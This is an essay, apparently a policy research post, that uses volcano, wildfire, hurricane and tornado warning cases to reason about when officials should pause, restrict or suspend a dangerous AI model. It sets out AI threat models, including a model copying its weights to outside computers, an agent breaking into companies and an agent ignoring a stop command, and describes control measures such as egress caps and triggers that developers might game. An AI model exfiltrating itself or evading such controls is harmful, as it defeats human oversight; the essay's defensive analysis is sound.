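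A steam explosion sent up a column of ash at about 3 p.m. the next day. The regional director of INGEOMINAS considered it a serious threat and recommended preparing to evacuate. A regional emergency committee met at 5 p.m., and its discussion included the agenda for a meeting two days later to improve the emergency plan. During the session, the Red Cross reported that conditions had returned to normal. Some accounts say that the radio and a priest in Armero told people to stay calm. At about 7:30 p.m. the regional Red Cross reportedly radioed its Armero office to order an evacuation, but the study team found no reports of a systematic effort to warn residents.

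The main eruption began at 9:08 p.m., according to the US Geological Survey's *Deadly Lahars from Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia*. Civil defence officials in a nearby town radioed the news to the regional director at about 9:45. The director tried to order Armero to evacuate but could not reach the town, where a storm was cutting off the electricity. Floodwater reached Armero at 11:25, and the largest lahar followed ten minutes later. Three quarters of the town's 28,700 inhabitants died.

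Local officials may have had up to an hour and 45 minutes to sound the alarm, according to the National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991), and many residents could have walked to higher ground in under half an hour. When the mud arrived, the mayor was reportedly telling someone over the radio that there was little danger. Officials told the study team that the mayor had imagined a slow flow that would leave plenty of time to act.

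In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Voight (1990) concludes that the government acted responsibly on the whole but was unwilling to accept the economic or political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Scientists had foreseen the hazard accurately but could not give a reliable last-minute warning. Voight calls the catastrophe "a calculated risk" and attributes it to "cumulative human error" rather than bad luck or faulty technology.

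The cost-loss rule would easily have justified an early evacuation. With the costs that Marzocchi and Woo used for Vesuvius, it favors evacuating a town for three months if an eruption would kill three in four residents and has a probability above about 1.3%. Colombian costs were different, and the 25% estimate was not tied to a particular period. But even a tenth of that estimate, a 2.5% chance over three months, would have exceeded the 1.3% threshold.

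Waiting could also have been defensible if a late evacuation had been likely to work. High ground was close, so a prompt warning might have saved nearly everyone. But officials were relying on a warning system they had not finished building. The meeting planned for 15 November was partly to decide how to relay a warning to Armero's residents.

Augliere (2016), in *Benchmarks*, says the town could have been evacuated after the eruption began if communications had worked. The National Research Council is more doubtful about an order given before anyone had seen a mudflow, arguing that people would not have gone out into the dark and rain for a vague reason. Another drawback of waiting was that residents would have found it easier to leave in daylight, with time to learn what a lahar was.

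A later eruption in Colombia showed that waiting can work when authorities are well prepared. When another volcano, Nevado del Huila, erupted at 9:45 one evening in 2008, more than 4,000 people left the town of Belalcázar. A lahar swept through less than an hour later and killed nobody. The authorities in Belalcázar had much less time than those in Armero, but they had better monitoring and could reach the residents.

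### West Altadena, 2025

In the Eaton fire near Los Angeles, the evacuation order came too late for western Altadena. The fire began on the evening of 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed nearly 9,400 structures, according to the South Pasadenan. PBS SoCal reports that just before midnight, firefighters in the field suggested evacuating the area from Altadena west to La Cañada Flintridge. The order for Altadena west of Lake Avenue did not go out until about 3:25 a.m., and nearly all of the deaths occurred there.

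County supervisors commissioned an outside review, McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025). It attributed delayed warnings to a lack of resources and outdated alert policies, according to Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). ABC7's *After-action report on LA County January wildfires finds 'series of weaknesses'* notes that the review did not explain why west Altadena's residents received no evacuation order until hours after people had reported flames there.

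Without that explanation, we cannot tell whether fear of a needless evacuation contributed to the delay. Waiting probably produced little new information, because wind had grounded the aircraft that would have watched the fire and the firefighters had already made their recommendation. An AI emergency office should therefore measure how long a warning takes to get from the engineer who notices a problem to the official who can sign a shutdown order. If that takes three hours and the lead time is four, the official has at most an hour to decide, and less if the shutdown itself takes time.

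### How long an AI official can wait

With AI, the time left before harm occurs can differ greatly from the time left for a shutdown to help. The table gives rough guesses for four kinds of danger.

| Danger | Time until serious harm | When a shutdown loses most of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| An agent making faulty payments | Minutes | As the payments go through |
| A model copying itself to outside computers | Hours to months | When a working copy is running elsewhere |
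| An agent slowly breaking into companies | Days or weeks | When it has installed tools that work without it |
| A model helping someone build a biological weapon | Months | When the person has the instructions |

If a model is helping someone build a weapon and that person still lacks one crucial instruction, a shutdown may be useful only today, even though an official who hears about it might think there are months to investigate. Once the person has that instruction, finding them matters far more than stopping the model. Automatic circuit breakers should handle faulty payments.

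Copying a model's weights can be slow enough to interrupt. If the weights take up a terabyte, sending them out at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. Capping outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed would extend the transfer to nine days. The cap could add a lot of lead time for little money, although it would not stop a thief who already had a copy or could use another connection.

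How long an official can wait depends on the chance that copies of the model have spread. In the two-stage example, suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance each hour of getting a copy out, after which a shutdown would prevent no harm. Waiting for a conclusive report is better than acting at once if the report will arrive within about 17 hours. If the chance is 50% an hour, the limit is less than three hours. An official who doesn't know which figure is right should ask whether the model can reach outside computers with enough processing power to run it.

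### Pausing to find out

A short, reversible pause can preserve the official's options while the developer investigates. If a week's shutdown costs $4 billion and the cost is proportional to time, a twelve-hour pause costs about $290 million. Suppose it freezes the situation completely, so that a shutdown afterwards still averts 90% of the damage. With a conclusive report at the end, the average cost is

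$0.29 billion + 5% × ($4 billion + $10 billion) = about $1 billion

That is much less than the $4.5 billion for acting today or the $2.7 billion for waiting with the model running. Even with the report that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, pausing costs about $2.6 billion on average.

The pause loses much of this advantage if copies are already running elsewhere. Its cost could also be far out of proportion to its length, as with the outage caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update. In the example, a pause that cost more than $2 billion would be worse than waiting if a late shutdown would still avert half of the damage.

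The investigators also need evidence they can gather while the model is off. They can check the outside companies' access records, read the model's logs and run a copy on an isolated computer. If the strange logins continue during the pause, somebody else has the credentials or another copy is running. If they stop, the model was probably responsible, although logins caused by a badly configured test would stop too.

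Most pauses will turn out to be needless, and fourteen of them cost as much as a week-long shutdown. On these figures, and assuming the report will be conclusive, pausing the model is better than leaving it running only if the chance of an attack is above about 0.7%. Below that, the official should leave the model on and wait for the report.

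## Graded responses, triggers written in advance and standing down

A short pause is one of several measures milder than a full shutdown. An official who can choose among them can act on weaker evidence and do less damage if the warning is false.

### Several steps instead of one switch

Each step has its own cost and effect, so it has its own threshold. In the invented case, a week's suspension costs $3 billion and averts $150 billion of a $300 billion loss. Suppose the official could also cap the data the model sends out, or stop it from acting on outside computers while still letting it answer questions. Each step includes the milder ones.

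| Step | Cost for a week | Loss averted | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the step above it in this table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap outgoing data | $0.15 billion | $45 billion | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Stop outside actions | $0.9 billion | $105 billion | 0.86% | 1.25% |
| Suspend the model | $3 billion | $150 billion | 2% | 4.7% |

The last column gives the right thresholds. Suspending the model is better than doing nothing when the probability is above 2%, but an official who can stop the model's outside actions should compare suspension with that milder step instead. Going from that step to suspension costs another $2.1 billion and averts another $45 billion, which is worthwhile only above 4.7%. Having the milder steps therefore lowers the threshold for doing something from 2% to 0.33% and raises the threshold for suspending the model from 2% to 4.7%.

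For the model with unexplained credentials, Bayes' rule gave a probability of 3.85%. At that probability, ignoring lost trust, stopping the model's outside actions would cost $8.4 billion on average, including the remaining expected damage. Suspending the model would cost $8.8 billion, and doing nothing would cost $11.6 billion.

A middle step can also be useless. If stopping outside actions averted only $60 billion in losses, it would never be the cheapest choice. The official should cap outgoing data below about 2.7% and suspend the model above that. A committee that cannot agree might still choose the middle step because it looks like a compromise.

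Officials should also be free to skip steps. If the first credible report already puts the probability at 10%, trying the mild measures first would waste lead time and might alert whoever is behind the attack. Irreversible steps, such as deleting the model's weights, need a much higher threshold because they would also destroy evidence.

### Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions opened new vents on 2 April 1991. The Aetas, an indigenous people living on its slopes, reported the explosions to PHIVOLCS, the national volcano institute. Its scientists could not tell whether an eruption was coming, but they recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometres, and about 5,000 Aetas moved into camps.

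American scientists joined them later that month. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, is the team's own account of what followed. Nobody had monitored Pinatubo before, so the scientists did not think they could promise a prediction. Instead, on 13 May they introduced five alert levels that described the volcano's degree of unrest.

| Level | Signs | Meaning |
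|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level unrest | No eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate earthquakes and evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within two weeks |
| 4 | Intense unrest | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

Civil defence offices and military commanders then wrote their own plans, loosely tied to the alert levels. Only the director of PHIVOLCS could change the level, so teams on different sides of the volcano could not announce different ones.

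The recommended evacuation zone grew as the danger increased and shrank afterwards.

| Date in 1991 | Alert level | Radius of evacuation zone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 2 | 10 km |
| 5 June | 3 | 10 km |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km on the west side |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km on all sides |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km |
| 15 June | 5 | 40 km |
| 18 June | 5 | 20 km |
| 4 September | 3 | 10 km |
| 4 December | 2 | 10 km |

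Two of the increases in alert level were based partly on mistakes. A false report of new lava contributed to Level 3, and the team declared Level 5 after observers wrongly thought they had seen a pyroclastic flow. Punongbayan and colleagues believe the second mistake helped, because it persuaded more people to leave. By then about 25,000 people had evacuated. On 10 June another 14,500 left Clark, an American air base near the volcano, and the mayor of the neighbouring city accused the Americans of "causing panic". Large explosions began two days later, and the main eruption came on 15 June.

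The eruption killed between 200 and 300 people. About 180 of them died under roofs that collapsed when a typhoon soaked the ash, a danger the scientists had not stressed enough. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* estimates that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives, and perhaps 20,000, along with at least $250 million in property. Monitoring and evacuation cost about $56 million, including earlier research. These estimates come from the agencies that made the forecasts, but the evacuation would have been worthwhile even if the estimated benefits were several times too high.

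Pinatubo was also a fairly easy test of the alert levels. One of the American scientists told Live Science's *Pinatubo* that the volcano's steady escalation gave people about the right amount of time to react, whereas many eruptions are more drawn out and make people impatient. Even so, the volcano became too active before the team could hold the rehearsal of its warning system planned for early June. *People's Response to Eruption Warning* surveyed 234 residents and found that 86% had received an evacuation order, but 30% of those got it at least two days after officials issued it. A delay that long could make an alert level useless if it gives only 24 hours' notice.

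The wording of the levels caused trouble too. The public read "possible within 24 hours" as a prediction, so journalists complained when a day passed without an explosion. One military commander thought it meant there were 24 hours left to evacuate.

A more serious problem appeared in July 1992, when lava began to pile up slowly in the crater. This was technically an eruption, though far less dangerous than the explosions of 1991, so PHIVOLCS declared Level 5. PHIVOLCS kept the evacuation zone at 10 kilometres, but Tayag and colleagues found that one local council had ordered people out of villages beyond it, expecting a repeat of the previous year. Most residents could not see any eruption. Punongbayan and colleagues think that months at Level 5 probably lost them some of the credibility they had earned.

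PHIVOLCS revised the levels on 9 December 1992. It reserved Level 5 for large explosive eruptions, moved small ones to Level 4, and replaced "24 hours" with "hours to days". An AI alert scale could easily repeat the original mistake of putting small and large events at the same level. A top level of "loss of control in progress", for example, would cover both an agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes and a model spreading across thousands of computers.

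### Whether to fix triggers in advance

The alert levels at Pinatubo left a lot to the scientists' judgement, since terms like "intense unrest" have no exact meaning. A stricter trigger uses a number or an event that anyone can check. It saves time because people have already settled what to do. It also helps an official resist pressure from a company or a minister, and lets investigators check later whether the official followed the plan.

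A strict trigger can fail if the danger takes a form that nobody expected. On 2 June 1991, one of the Pinatubo scientists worried that the alert levels did not allow for an eruption with little further warning, and the first big explosion, on 12 June, happened much like that. People can also game a trigger. A developer that must act when a model passes half of a set of hacking tests has a reason to choose harder tests or to try less hard to bring out the model's abilities.

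Even people who want to cooperate may disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When players did not know where the threshold for disaster was, cooperation collapsed because each expected the others to contribute less.

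These objections are good reasons to let officials act before a trigger is met, but weaker reasons to let them ignore a trigger that has been met, as a Florida county did in 2022.

### Lee County and Hurricane Ian, 2022

Hurricane Ian reached Lee County, on Florida's Gulf coast, at 3:05 p.m. on Wednesday 28 September 2022. It caused more than 150 direct and indirect deaths (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues' 2023 *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ian*). Storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, killed 41 people, 36 of them in Lee County (ABC Action News' *NHC says Hurricane Ian is the costliest storm to ever hit Florida*).

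Lee County's written plan set graded evacuation zones, starting with Zone A, the barrier islands and shoreline. Even a 10% chance of a six-foot surge was enough to evacuate Zone A, according to GBH's *Florida officials face questions over the late evacuation order in Lee County* (2022). The television station Fox 4 cites a different trigger from the plan, a 40% chance of a four-foot surge. At 11 p.m. on Sunday, 64 hours before landfall, government forecasts met both triggers, with a 40% to 49% chance of a surge of at least six feet and a 50% to 69% chance of at least four.

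The county issued its first order at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, after half of those 64 hours had passed. It covered Zone A and parts of Zone B, and the county expanded it twice that day. Neighbouring Charlotte County had announced an evacuation on Monday afternoon, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald.

County officials said they had waited because they did not know enough. Their internal record lists "uncertainty in storm track and lack of storm surge data" (Fox 4's *The Evacuation Investigation*). County manager Roger Desjarlais said they had considered an order on Monday but "the timing just wasn't right" (WUSF, 2022). He also argued that the storm would probably go elsewhere because earlier forecasts had put the county right in its path (CNN, 2022).

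None of this justifies ignoring a 10% trigger, which is meant for storms that will probably miss. The county's best defence is that the forecast for the peak surge rose from 7 feet to 12 only a day before landfall, as WUSF (2023) reported. That explains why officials did not evacuate a larger area earlier, but the trigger for Zone A was six feet, which even the 7-foot forecast exceeded.

Lee County's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023) maintains that the timing matched its plans. This may be partly true, because the county also had a "Just-in-Time" approach to evacuation, which it adopted after evacuating too many people in the past. WGCU (2022) reports that even this approach called for the most vulnerable coastal residents to leave 48 hours before landfall, which would have been Monday afternoon.

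Nobody knows how many people an earlier order would have saved. The county's shelters were less than 10% full on the evening of landfall, and officials had already asked police and firefighters on the islands to urge people to leave. Some residents would probably have stayed whenever the order came. But those who needed time to arrange transport or be persuaded had a day less than the plan would have given them.

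The written trigger made officials accountable, since reporters could compare the plan with a public forecast, but it did not make them act quickly because they could ignore it without explaining why. A better rule would have Zone A evacuate automatically when the forecast reaches the threshold, unless a named official signs a written reason not to within, say, two hours. The county's review recommends telling residents the evacuation thresholds as a storm approaches, which would also make the thresholds harder for officials to ignore.

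### If-then commitments by AI developers

Leading AI companies have their own written triggers. In a frontier safety policy, a developer says in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. People often call these promises if-then commitments.

AI developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but governments now require some of them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might pass it. In China,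 the Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed a voluntary framework in which a model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on its release or further development.

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that Mengesha reviewed had clear internal triggers and named the people who would decide. The companies also promised to withhold any model that lacked the required safeguards. But the triggers mostly concern a company's actions before release. Mengesha found no triggers for several plausible emergencies, including a model that copies itself to outside computers but then fails to improve itself.

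Mengesha also notes that Anthropic's proposals would let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same threshold without similar ones. This protects a careful company from being the only one to slow down. But if every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards.

The larger difficulty, reported by Mengesha and colleagues, is that thresholds differ between companies and outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. They drew this finding from earlier research rather than their own tests, but it fits how the policies work. Lee County's triggers depended on a public forecast from an independent agency, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its test results meet its own trigger.

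Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for a set of imagined emergencies. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Companies may resist because precise triggers limit their freedom to respond to competitors. A badly chosen trigger could also produce false alarms that discredit the whole system. The registry would need independent testers, because a bond is of little use if only the developer can tell whether the trigger has been met.

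Until such testers exist, an emergency office should base its triggers on evidence it can check without the developer's help. For example, it could order a developer to stop a model from acting on outside systems if two outside companies confirm unauthorised logins by the model and the developer cannot explain them within six hours. The six hours would give the developer time to report that a badly configured test caused the logins.

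### Deciding when to stop

An emergency action needs a threshold for ending as well as for starting. Suppose the official suspended the model when the probability of an attack was 6%, and a week's investigation has reduced it to 3%. If the figures in the first table also apply to the second week, the official should restore the model but keep it from acting on outside computers. At 1%, the cap on outgoing data would be enough, and below 0.33% the official should lift the cap too.

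The $3 billion already spent on the suspension can't be recovered, so only the cost of the next week matters to this decision. If customers' backup arrangements were starting to fail and another week's suspension would cost $5 billion, the probability needed to justify continuing it would rise from 4.7% to about 9%.

Officials may find it hard to ignore what they have already spent. Lifting an order after an expensive week can look like an admission that it was a mistake, and if harm follows, people will blame whoever lifted it. One remedy is to have every order expire after a fixed period unless an official renews it with a new estimate of the danger. It would help if someone other than the person who gave the order decided whether to renew it. An expiry date might have prompted PHIVOLCS to lower the alert sooner in 1992, when Level 5 lasted almost five months, including 40 days after the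 lava stopped growing. The 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière lasted four months.

Lowering an alert too early is also dangerous, because earthquakes at a volcano can fade just before an eruption, when magma is so close to the surface that it no longer has to break rock. The Pinatubo team therefore included waiting periods in its original alert scheme. After activity fell, the team would wait a week before lowering the alert from Level 4 to Level 3, and 72 hours before lowering it from Level 3 to Level 2. The 1992 revision extended both waits to two weeks. Waiting periods also prevent officials from lifting an order one day and reimposing it the next, which could be worse than leaving it in place.

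A quiet week is less reassuring after an AI shutdown than after an evacuation, because a suspended model causes no incidents whether or not it is dangerous. The conditions for restoring it should therefore depend on what investigators have found. In the unexplained credentials case, the official could require that the developer has found the cause, that the outside companies have cancelled the credentials, and that a search has turned up no other copies. The official should write these conditions into the original order, before anyone knows which will be hard to meet.

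Return can also be gradual. Lee County (2018) set out conditions for letting evacuees go home, such as that floodwater has drained from their houses and that the sewers or an emergency substitute are working. Its plan also allows "Look and Leave" visits, in which residents briefly check their property while the area is still unsafe. An AI company could similarly give customers a supervised hour to retrieve their files and finish interrupted jobs. It could then restore the model to a small share of users and closely monitor the model's outside connections before letting everyone back.

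Standing down becomes harder when the danger keeps returning, as it did in the Icelandic town of Grindavík. Authorities ordered its roughly 3,800 residents out on 10 November 2023, as magma moved beneath the town, but soon allowed short visits to collect belongings. An eruption began to the north on 18 December, and just before Christmas the authorities let residents sleep at home again. Early on 14 January 2024 they ordered everyone out again. A few hours later, lava broke through at the edge of the town and destroyed three houses.

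The December return was therefore brief, but it did not lead to a disaster, because the authorities kept monitoring the volcano and could empty the town within hours. In February they let people back at their own risk but advised them not to stay overnight. Cracks in the ground were also a danger, and a worker had disappeared into one in January. More eruptions and evacuations followed, and most homeowners accepted a government offer to buy their houses.

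Officials can restore an AI model on less certain evidence if they know they can suspend it again just as quickly. They should test their ability to do so before restoring it. But each suspension disrupts users and makes it harder for them to plan. After a second or third suspension, officials should consider whether hospitals and banks would be better off moving to another model permanently.

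## Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

An official who has suspended an AI model twice over false alarms may worry that nobody will take a third order seriously. Emergency managers have had the same worry for decades. It assumes that false alarms lower trust, that people who trust warnings less respond to them less, and that more people die as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a family can resent the last evacuation and still leave for the next hurricane, and someone who ignores a warning comes to no harm if the storm turns away.

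### Hurricanes and near misses

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported laboratory experiments on the cry-wolf effect. Experimenters told volunteers that they would soon receive an electric shock, then told them it had been cancelled. When the experimenters repeated the threat, measures such as heart rate showed less fear than before. But the experiments measured fear, not protective action. The volunteers also knew only what the experimenters told them, whereas people facing a hurricane can watch the forecast themselves.

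Research on real evacuations found a much weaker effect. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) reports the results of 271 interviews with residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach. About 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times. For the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay. Of these, 81% had stayed for both earlier storms, and only a few blamed false alarms. Their most common reason was that they thought their homes were safe.

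This is a fairly mild test, because Fran came after only one recent false alarm. Fran was also the stronger storm, so more people might have left for it even if Bertha had reduced their trust in officials. Dow did conclude that officials had lost significant credibility. Residents relied more on the Weather Channel, and very few said an official order would determine whether they left next time. Without interviews from before Bertha, it is hard to tell how much of this was new. The study therefore gives some support to the claim that false alarms lower trust, but little to the claim that they keep people at home.

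Repeated threats might also wear people out. WKMG's *Hurricane fatigue* (2026) reports that mental health experts in Florida see a cycle of stress and exhaustion that can affect how people respond to danger. If they are right, accurate warnings could have the same effect as false ones. But this is professional opinion, and the report includes no measurement of how many people stayed home because of fatigue.

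Hurricanes Bertha and Fran were near misses that brought damaging winds to South Carolina. *False Alarms and Close Calls* (Barnes and colleagues, 2007) argues that sorting warnings only into hits and false alarms obscures near misses, and proposes a scale that counts a warning as partly correct when the event nearly happens.

Many people make a similar distinction. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 Americans what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, including a few who mentioned lies. About 7% described a test or a faulty siren.

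A faulty siren may make people more likely to ignore the next warning than a near miss does. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State with a warning system for a dam upstream. The mayor says that after repeated false alarms, nobody comes to the evacuation site. Those residents had learned that the sirens were unreliable, whereas people who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha had learned only that hurricanes can change course.

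### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide more data because false alarms are frequent. About three in four US warnings are false, and the share varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher.

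This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but it is indirect. Simmons and Sutter did not know whether the victims had heard a warning, distrusted it or tried to shelter. Areas with many false alarms might also differ in ways that were not included in the analysis, such as how many people had a safe place to go.

Even if false alarms do make people ignore the next warning, issuing fewer warnings would not necessarily save lives. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, so a change that improved one and worsened the other would achieve little. US forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, this reduced false alarms but also made forecasters more likely to miss tornadoes and gave residents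 less time to take cover.

Surveys can show more of how a false alarm might lead to a later death. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. A conference version (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, which the researchers matched to official warning records. People's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the local record. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust, so a forecaster can't protect trust simply by warning less.

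Trainor and colleagues telephoned people within a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done in response to a real warning, rather than an imagined one. In counties where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that they had sheltered rather than done nothing were about 39% lower.

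However, the 804 people lived in just 17 counties, so there were at most 17 false alarm ratios to compare. Other differences between the counties, which ranged from rural Oklahoma to the Bronx, could have affected the result. Only 11% of the households the team tried to reach took part. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution in interpreting their results.

Oddly, they also found that people's estimates of how often false alarms happened did not predict whether they had acted. These estimates were usually far too low. About 65% of people rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. False alarms may weaken the habit of sheltering without people noticing, or the counties may have differed in some other way that reduced sheltering.

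In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people ignore tornado warnings. On average, participants thought 39% of their local warnings were false alarms, when the true figure was about 87%. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether participants said they had acted on a warning. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, possibly because people who follow warnings closely both take shelter more often and notice more false alarms.

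Lim and colleagues also asked how a false alarm would affect people's behaviour. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. Relief and gratitude were among the most common emotions after a false alarm, and anger did not increase significantly. These answers are encouraging, but people may not behave as they predict.

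| Study | False alarms | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Intended action | Less trust and less intended action among people who saw more errors |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual and perceived ratios | Action recalled within a month | Less action where the actual ratio was higher, no link with the perceived ratio |
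| Lim and colleagues | Actual and perceived ratios | Action recalled in a later survey | No link with the actual ratio, slightly more action where the perceived ratio was higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Perceived and actual false alarm ratios were almost unrelated in the two surveys that measured both, so an effect of one is little evidence of an effect of the other. Intentions are also a poor substitute for behaviour, since a warning is easier to ignore when the tornado is hypothetical. The locations differed too. In the southeastern surveys, about 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and few lived where warnings were usually right. If trust falls mainly when a good system becomes a mediocre one, those surveys would not have detected the decline.

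### Experiments

In an experiment, researchers can decide who receives the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had nearly 400 students play the manager of a road-salting company. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. The students received computer-generated advice over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. For some students, the advice was to salt when the chance of a freeze reached 10%, and for others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%.

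The last column of the table shows how much more often decisions matched the advice among students who saw it than among students who saw none.

| Computer recommends salting at | False alarm ratio | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Influence of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 5% |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 16% |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 17% |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 0% |

The most cautious computer influenced people's decisions less than the one that used the correct threshold. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first controlled evidence of a significant, though moderate, cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. People were probably right to discount some of the cautious computer's advice, because salting at a 10% chance of a freeze wasted money.

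Students reported the most trust in the computer with the fewest false alarms, but its advice had no influence. It missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so students had good reason to salt when it told them not to. An official who measured only stated trust would have thought this system was the best.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel tested false alarms and missed alarms separately in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2024). They gave members of the British public 500 points at the start of each of ten imaginary seasons and asked how many they would spend on protection against extreme weather. In the first nine seasons, one group received forecasts prone to false alarms. About 57% of its warnings were false, compared with 28% in a group with accurate forecasts. Another group received forecasts that often missed extreme seasons.

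After many false alarms, people paid less for protection when they received a warning. After many missed events, they paid more whether or not they received one. The forecast's stated chance of extreme weather had a much larger effect than either, and people still paid more when that chance was higher.

The experiments involve small stakes and compress years of experience into an hour or less, so their exact figures won't carry over to a hurricane. But the direction of the results is fairly consistent. False alarms probably make people trust and respond to warnings less, though the effect is smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and what people know about the present danger usually matters more. The link between false alarms and deaths is less certain because it depends mainly on one statistical study.

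### Choosing a threshold when people remember

Roulston and Smith found that if false alarms do reduce response, forecasters may need to warn less often than the cost-loss rule suggests. A simplified version of their model, with invented figures, shows why.

Suppose a full response to a flood warning costs a town $1 million and prevents $100 million of damage if the flood comes, so the cost-loss ratio is 1%. Over several years, forecasters see 100 threats with a 2% chance of flooding, 20 with a 10% chance and five with a 60% chance. The chance of flooding is above the cost-loss ratio every time, so forecasters should warn about all of the threats if everyone will respond.

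Now suppose that people respond less when more warnings are false. If the public is mildly intolerant, the share who respond falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point rise in the false alarm ratio. If it is very intolerant, the share falls by a full point. A warning costs less and saves less when fewer people respond. The last three columns show the town's net savings.

| Forecasters warn at | False alarm ratio | Everyone responds | Mildly intolerant public | Very intolerant public |
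|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | $575 million | $304 million | $32 million |
| 10% | 80% | $475 million | $285 million | $95 million |
| 60% | 40% | $295 million | $236 million | $177 million |

Forecasters should still warn at a 2% chance of flooding if the public is mildly intolerant of false alarms, but should wait for a 60% chance if it is very intolerant, even though they would then give no warning before four of the seven expected floods. The right threshold therefore depends on how strongly people react to false alarms, and the field studies disagree about that. The evidence from the southeastern United States would favour warning early, while the tornado deaths give some reason to hold back. A forecaster who fears prosecution for a missed event may warn more often than either set of evidence would justify.

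In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness and the efficiency of flood early warning systems*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) simulate how trust in flood warnings changes over time. In their model, accurate warnings build trust and errors reduce it, while the memory of past floods fades. They find that changes in trust matter more in a society that has built defences and rarely floods than in one that floods often. This is probably because residents of the protected society seldom see a warning come true. They also find that trust becomes more important as forecasts improve, because even an accurate forecast is no help if nobody acts on it.

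Both models assume a form for the cry-wolf effect, rather than measuring it, and work out the consequences. They show that a warning office may need to change its threshold over time, because people can become less responsive after a run of false alarms.

### Remedies

The best-tested remedy is to state the probability. In the salting game, with the computer's threshold at 20%, telling students the chance of a freeze increased the influence of the advice from 11% to 20% and improved their decisions. Raising the threshold to 30%, which produced fewer false alarms, had no significant effect.

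In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) found a similar benefit. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could buy protection against a possible loss of 100 tokens. For some, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of loss was above 75%. Players who saw the probability bought protection in 88% of the rounds when it was worth buying, compared with 62% for those who saw only a recommendation and 82% for those who saw both.

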